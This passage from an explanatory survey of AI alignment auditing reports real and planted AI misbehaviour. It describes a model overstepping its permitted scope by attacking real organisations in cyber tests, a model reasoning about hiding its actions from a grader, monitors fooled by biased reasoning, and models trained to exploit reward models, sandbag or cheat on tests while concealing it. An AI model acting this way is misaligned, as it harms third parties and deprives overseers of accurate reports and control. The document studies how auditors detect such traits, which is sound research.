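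The edited replays avoid both problems because they keep the context and change only the evidence. They suggest that the model's doubts, when it had them, did little to restrain it. In one replay it wrote that it was looking at the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless". But certainty did change its behaviour. When the researchers inserted a line stating that a host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

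The model's own recent actions also affected its behaviour. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90 percent of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 percent of the time if it came three turns earlier. The model's answers to follow-up questions were also inconsistent. It acknowledged possible harm 13 percent of the time, but 27 percent of the time when the question came with a promise that the operators wouldn't see the reply.

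The same methods gave a different explanation for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a company with almost the same name as its fictional target. The model wrote openly that the company was real. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business made no difference, and the model still engaged with the site in about two-thirds of replays. A banner forbidding access reduced this to 23 percent, mostly harmless reading, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. Researchers could therefore establish, without examining the model's activations, that it was mistaken about what it was permitted to do.

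Replays also showed that the third model, an internal research model, was less likely to stop than its original transcript suggested. In the original run, it broke into another organisation's system, recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

The evidence from model internals came mainly from natural language autoencoders, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. As with a sparse autoencoder, training does not directly reward true descriptions,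 and the descriptions can contain made-up claims.

For example, while Mythos 5 was filling in a payment form that it called simulated, the tool's description was that a real payment page had loaded. The 19 percent in the table is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool produces such descriptions when a model is in a genuine simulation. A second tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. It found signs of words like "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often when the model called its surroundings simulated (11.6 percent of positions, against 8.2 percent in comparable text).

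In 4 percent of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless, the autoencoder repeatedly described the model as rationalising. Anthropic points out that a phrase like "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation. The company considered the internal evidence inconclusive by itself, and said it trusted the written reasoning and follow-up answers most because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

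The search for a cause in training was inconclusive. One likely contributor was a decision to leave out some tasks that rewarded the model for giving up when it met a legitimate obstacle. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, a version trained with more of these tasks scored 2.8, and the released model scored 4.1.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognise tests. The same question arose with Sonnet 4.5.

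Anthropic's simulated exercises can't easily settle this. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. Recognising a test can evidently make a model more careful or more reckless, so researchers can't assume that it always improves the results.

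### How far written reasoning can be trusted

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what leads to the model's answer. One way to test this is to change something in the prompt that affects the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it. Another is to change the reasoning and see whether the model's actions change accordingly.

The replays of the internal research model are a test of the second kind. When researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, the model backed down every time. It continued every time after a statement that the environment was simulated, and backed down in 14 percent of replays after a neutral statement. Its written reasoning therefore strongly influenced its actions. In Mythos 5, new evidence changed what the model wrote about its surroundings but left its actions much the same. So faithfulness can differ between models,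 and perhaps between moments in the same run.

A model's written reasoning can also omit some of its thinking. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a training episode in which Claude Mythos Preview reasoned internally about hiding its actions from a grader but wrote none of this down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested, and they checked their examples with other methods.

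Even complete reasoning can mislead a reader if it is biased. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model that looks for dangerous behaviour, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50 percent when it could not. The reasoning emphatically claimed that everything was simulated, and the monitor also treated this as true.

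These problems may get worse. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it is less useful for detecting what the model is doing. A model that can reason without writing it down, as Mythos 5.2 can, doesn't necessarily leave important reasoning out of its chain of thought. But written reasoning is most informative on tasks that a model can't do without it, and the newest models need it for fewer and fewer tasks.

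### Anthropic's change of priorities

Jack Lindsey's post, published on 3 December 2026, describes a change in the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. For years the team mainly aimed to understand networks fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models for misalignment that they don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research, but now studies models' thinking at several levels of abstraction.

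The investigations were one reason for the change. Lindsey cites both reports on the cybersecurity incidents and notes that such cases often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its context drove the decision. A list of components isn't enough to answer these questions about beliefs, goals and reasons. His other main reason is that reading outputs and written reasoning may become less dependable for catching problems. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier.

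The change is a judgment about what safety work needs soon, and it doesn't show that full decomposition is impossible. The cases give the new plan mixed support. Evidence from model internals was decisive for Sonnet 4.5, because only steering could reveal the effect of recognition that the model did not put into words. The Gemini study didn't need such evidence, and it was the weakest evidence in the Mythos 5 investigation. The case for monitoring activations therefore rests largely on the expectation that written reasoning will become less informative. The reports on Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra support that expectation.

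Real incidents are also a poor test of the new tools. Nobody knows what Mythos 5 believed when it uploaded the package, so nobody can check whether the autoencoder's descriptions are true. Such a check requires a model that someone has deliberately given a hidden trait.

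## Contests to find a hidden trait with different tools

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a secret trait, and other people or AI agents try to identify it. The organisers know the answer, so they can count how often auditors succeed with each tool. Auditing games compare behavioural and internal methods more directly than any other kind of experiment.

### A hidden goal and four teams

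In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a game around a chatbot with a secret goal. Companies train chatbots using a second network, called a reward model, which scores the chatbot's answers, and these scores contain systematic errors. The chatbot's secret goal was to exploit such errors, whether or not this helped users.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the game, describe two stages of training. The first used documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, including a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advising users to see a doctor. The second taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so. This stage left out the other five, so if the model acted on those too, that would suggest it had learned the general goal and not just 47 separate habits.

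Four teams investigated the model, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. The three teams that had its weights and samples of its training data all found the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages through an API, and it failed despite extensive efforts. Marks described such audits as taking teams "a few days".

Access to the weights and data evidently helped, but the three successful teams received both, so the game can't show which kind of access helped. There were also only four teams. Even if access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the chance that it would be the API-only team was one in four.

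Researchers found clues in both the model's behaviour and its internals. Sparse autoencoder features related to the goal were active even during harmless requests. The model also revealed the goal when researchers made it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, apparently because it had learned to conceal the goal only when writing as the assistant. This method relies only on behaviour, but it requires control over the raw text that the model receives. Chat services usually don't allow that, so an auditor may need more access than an ordinary user has, even to study behaviour.

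### The same game with AI auditors

People can't play again once they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh every time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the game to agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent won 13 percent of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42 percent. They had used the same game to develop the agents, so both figures may overstate how well the agents would do on a new model.

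Running more agents only partly solves the problem. If each wins 13 percent of the time, ten independent runs have about a 75 percent chance of including at least one win (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). But a real auditor would have ten conflicting reports and no way to look up the answer.

Bricken's group found that interpretability and searching the training data by meaning were the keys to winning. However, the autoencoder helped only when the researchers had trained it on the same data as the model, including the invented documents. The agents failed when they used an autoencoder trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the successful autoencoder was a complicated way of searching the training data. If so, access to the data explains some of the success credited to interpretability.

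To separate the two, Fraser-Taliente's group trained a new autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on generic text without the invented documents. The natural language autoencoder, the tool from the Mythos 5 investigation, describes activations in words. An agent won if it established that the model knew its habits exploited reward models.

| What the agent could use besides chat | Result |
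|---|---|
| No training data | The natural language autoencoder led to some wins, and the sparse autoencoder did not help |
| All the training data | The natural language autoencoder raised the win rate, and the sparse autoencoder did not reliably help |
| Only the data from the first stage, with the invented documents | Search alone did well, and the natural language autoencoder added nothing |

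Agents did better with only the first-stage data than with all the data. They assumed that misbehaviour came from later training, so when they had the later data, they mostly searched there. Without it, they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. A good guess about where to look helped more here than any tool for reading activations.

The wins without training data are still the best result for internal methods in this game, but they were rare. Noqta (2026) reports success rates of 12 to 15 percent for agents with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3 percent for agents without one. The autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. It mainly helped them identify the goal behind a habit they had already seen, such as adding chocolate to an omelette.

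The natural language autoencoder began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it already contained what that model had learned from the documents. Some of the answer may have come from that knowledge rather than from the activations. The activations probably mattered too, because the output of versions trained at a later layer included individual preferences but not reward models. Researchers could check by giving the autoencoder activations from a model without the hidden goal and seeing whether its output still mentions reward models.

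### AuditBench

Testing a tool on one model can't show whether the tool works in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, made by training each of 14 traits into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. Some traits, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others are harder to trigger, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praise given only to Anthropic's researchers.

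The researchers taught half the models their trait through 3,000 example conversations, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half through 40,000 documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess. One method used only examples in which the model does not reveal its trait. The stronger method also penalised confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before this training, models taught from documents confessed in response to about 51 percent of test prompts, and those taught from conversations to about 9 percent. After the stronger training, the rates fell to about 2 and 1 percent, respectively.

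The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in all but one of 13 set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it won if any of them was right. With 16 runs for every model and set-up, that comes to 56 × 16 × 13 = 11,648 audits. These are some of the average success rates:

| Extra tool | Uses internals | Success |
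|---|---|---|
| Continue raw text, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Write the user's messages, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Continue a reply that the auditor has begun, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The first three tools without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Read transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | No | 30.9% |
| Steer the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

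The helper wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them and returned the results. Without it, the three best tools were no better than ordinary chat, so the new kinds of access helped little unless they were used systematically.

The comparison with internal tools is somewhat unfair because the autoencoder and two other tools for reading activations covered only 50 fixed, generic prompts, so the auditor couldn't point them at a suspicious topic. Sheshadri's group put considerable work into filtering the output but didn't give these tools a helper that chose new prompts. The behavioural tools were better as built, but we can't tell from these results how the internal tools would do with the same support.

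The way the models had acquired their traits affected the success rate at least as much as the choice of tool. On models with the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average if the models were taught from documents, but made almost no difference if they were taught from conversations. With the stronger training, the internal tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The best behavioural tool reached 82.6 to 86.6 percent on models taught from documents, probably because a model that continues raw text tends to reproduce the kind of document it learned from. On the hardest models, which combined conversations with the stronger training, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

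In the LessWrong discussion of *AuditBench*, one commenter was surprised that training a model to resist questions had also made internal tools less useful, and took this as a setback for top-down interpretability in auditing. Someone replying agreed, but thought the result counted mainly against today's methods, because so many others are possible. The label "top-down" fits steering and some of the other internal tools, but it also fits the winning methods, which studied only behaviour.

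### When good evidence doesn't help

Some tools made the auditor do worse, which is odd because an auditor with an extra tool could still chat as before. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce good evidence without helping an agent reach the right answer.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never used the tool. Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as usual and pursued ideas the summaries had suggested, such as self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those.

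The hardest step was getting from a clue to a hypothesis. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was close to the answer, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Agents also misread behavioural evidence. Petri's summaries described one model's hidden trait, which was becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but agents mistook it for flattery.

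Internal tools did sometimes help. With ordinary chat, the agent identified one model's opposition to AI regulation in only one of 16 runs. With the autoencoder it succeeded in eight, because features about government and regulation gave it topics to ask about. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two behavioural tools that used a helper. For the model that praised Anthropic's researchers, no internal tool helped, but having the model write the user's messages led to success in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another. The model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed the condition that triggered the praise.

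Sheshadri's group acknowledges that a stronger agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same evidence. The size of the gap depends partly on which agent is used.

### Tools that describe activations in words

*AuditBench* also included an activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model playing the word game Taboo. The model must get the user to guess "tree" without writing the word, and the oracle's answers reveal both the aim and the word. With the oracle, 14 of 16 runs on the model that opposed AI regulation succeeded, the best result for an internal tool on that model.

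However, a fluent answer may contain little information about the model's hidden state. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and give an answer that anyone could have inferred from the transcript. The question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple changes in wording moved the scores by up to 10 percent. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about making a brand name memorable.

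Natural language autoencoders avoid the problem of leading questions because they work without questions, but they also produce false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation included the false claim that the passage named a particular chronicle. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general subject were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. These patterns come from claims about the text, which researchers can check. It is unknown whether they also hold for claims about what a model believes or intends.

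In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe themselves. They gave a known trait to each of hundreds of copies of a model, then trained one small set of extra weights that made every copy report its own trait. These weights should also make a new model report a trait that the researchers don't know. On *AuditBench*, auditors with this tool succeeded 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool and 44 percent for the best internal one. Sheshadri's revised figure for the best behavioural tool is 58.0 percent, so the lead may have almost disappeared.

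With the adapter, a version of the model from the first game revealed 16 of its 52 preferences, up from two without it. One of the 16 was a preference it had never been trained to act on. However, the model's answers never included the goal that united the preferences. The natural language autoencoder helped uncover that goal but did not increase the number of preferences found.

The adapter raises false alarms as well. Shenoy's group tested it on two models that underperform on purpose, called sandbagging, from a UK AISI game in which ten detection methods had failed. It reported something like sandbagging in 33.0 percent of answers, but also in 15.8 percent of answers from comparable models that didn't sandbag. If one model in ten sandbagged, a single report of it would be right only about 19 percent of the time:

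(0.1 × 0.33) / (0.1 × 0.33 + 0.9 × 0.158) ≈ 0.19

### Limits of planted traits

Most auditing games don't measure false alarms, because every model has a hidden trait and the auditors know it. They need models without one as controls, just as tests of saliency maps need random networks. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included such controls. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. That is encouraging, but the test covered only five models, and the saboteurs had no training in concealment.

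Planted traits may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, whereas a trait that emerges during ordinary training could be more spread out. Training on documents that describe the trait makes it easier still, since an auditor can win by recovering a document without understanding the model. In other ways the games are harder than real audits. Some planted traits, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, are stranger than most faults that auditors would think to look for, and few real models have been trained on thousands of examples of not admitting to a trait.

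*AuditBench* has 896 audits for each tool but only 14 traits, so its effective sample is smaller than the number of audits. If a tool always found half of the traits and never found the other half, its 50 percent success rate would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/14), or about 13 points, as an estimate for new traits. Comparing tools on the same traits reduces the uncertainty, but the gap between 58 and 53 percent is still weak evidence about which tool would do better on a new trait.

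In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI agent looked for odd answers that a model gave to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function's results in 26 of 30 answers. The names of the function's parameters had apparently caused the error, which appeared in only one of 30 answers after the agent changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

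The researchers then gave a second agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. In tests with two target models and agents from three companies, none of the three tools improved the predictions. The tools influenced the agents' answers, but misled the agents about as often as they helped. The natural language autoencoder's output usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but it stated that the detail caused the behaviour for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

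This test is close to the one that *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* proposed, but it differs from an audit because the models weren't hiding anything and the conversation already showed the behaviour. The agents also weren't allowed to steer the model or patch its activations, so the result isn't evidence against those methods. An auditor with access to the model could simply run the edit, and a full investigation of this kind cost one or two dollars.

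The scoring of these games also favours descriptions of character in ordinary words, such as "the model flatters its users". An auditor who guessed the trait from three conversations, knowing nothing about its mechanism, would beat one who found the neurons responsible but couldn't put the trait into words. Even the goal in the first game, which the researchers called the root cause, explains why the model has its habits but not how its parts produce them.

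### Results that would favour each approach

Behavioural methods are ahead so far, mainly because of their results on models that learned their traits from documents. The case for these methods would be much stronger if they also beat internal tools that had the same helper and the same number of prompts, on models that conceal their traits well and whose traits emerged without such documents. Neither kind of tool achieved much on the hardest models in *AuditBench*.

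Tools that describe activations in words should be judged on whether they are better than reading the transcript at finding behaviour that nobody planted, and whether they raise few false alarms on models without such behaviour. Karvonen and Ong's group looked for the improvement over reading the transcript and didn't find it.

Bottom-up methods would have the greatest advantage in a game where the trait appears only after a trigger that no auditor tries. An auditor who found the mechanism in the weights could prove it by predicting which neurons to ablate to remove the trait without changing the model's other behaviour. Shone and Dunlap's audits with neurons come closest to this, but they need the original model for comparison. None of the 13 set-ups in *AuditBench* gave the auditor access to single neurons.
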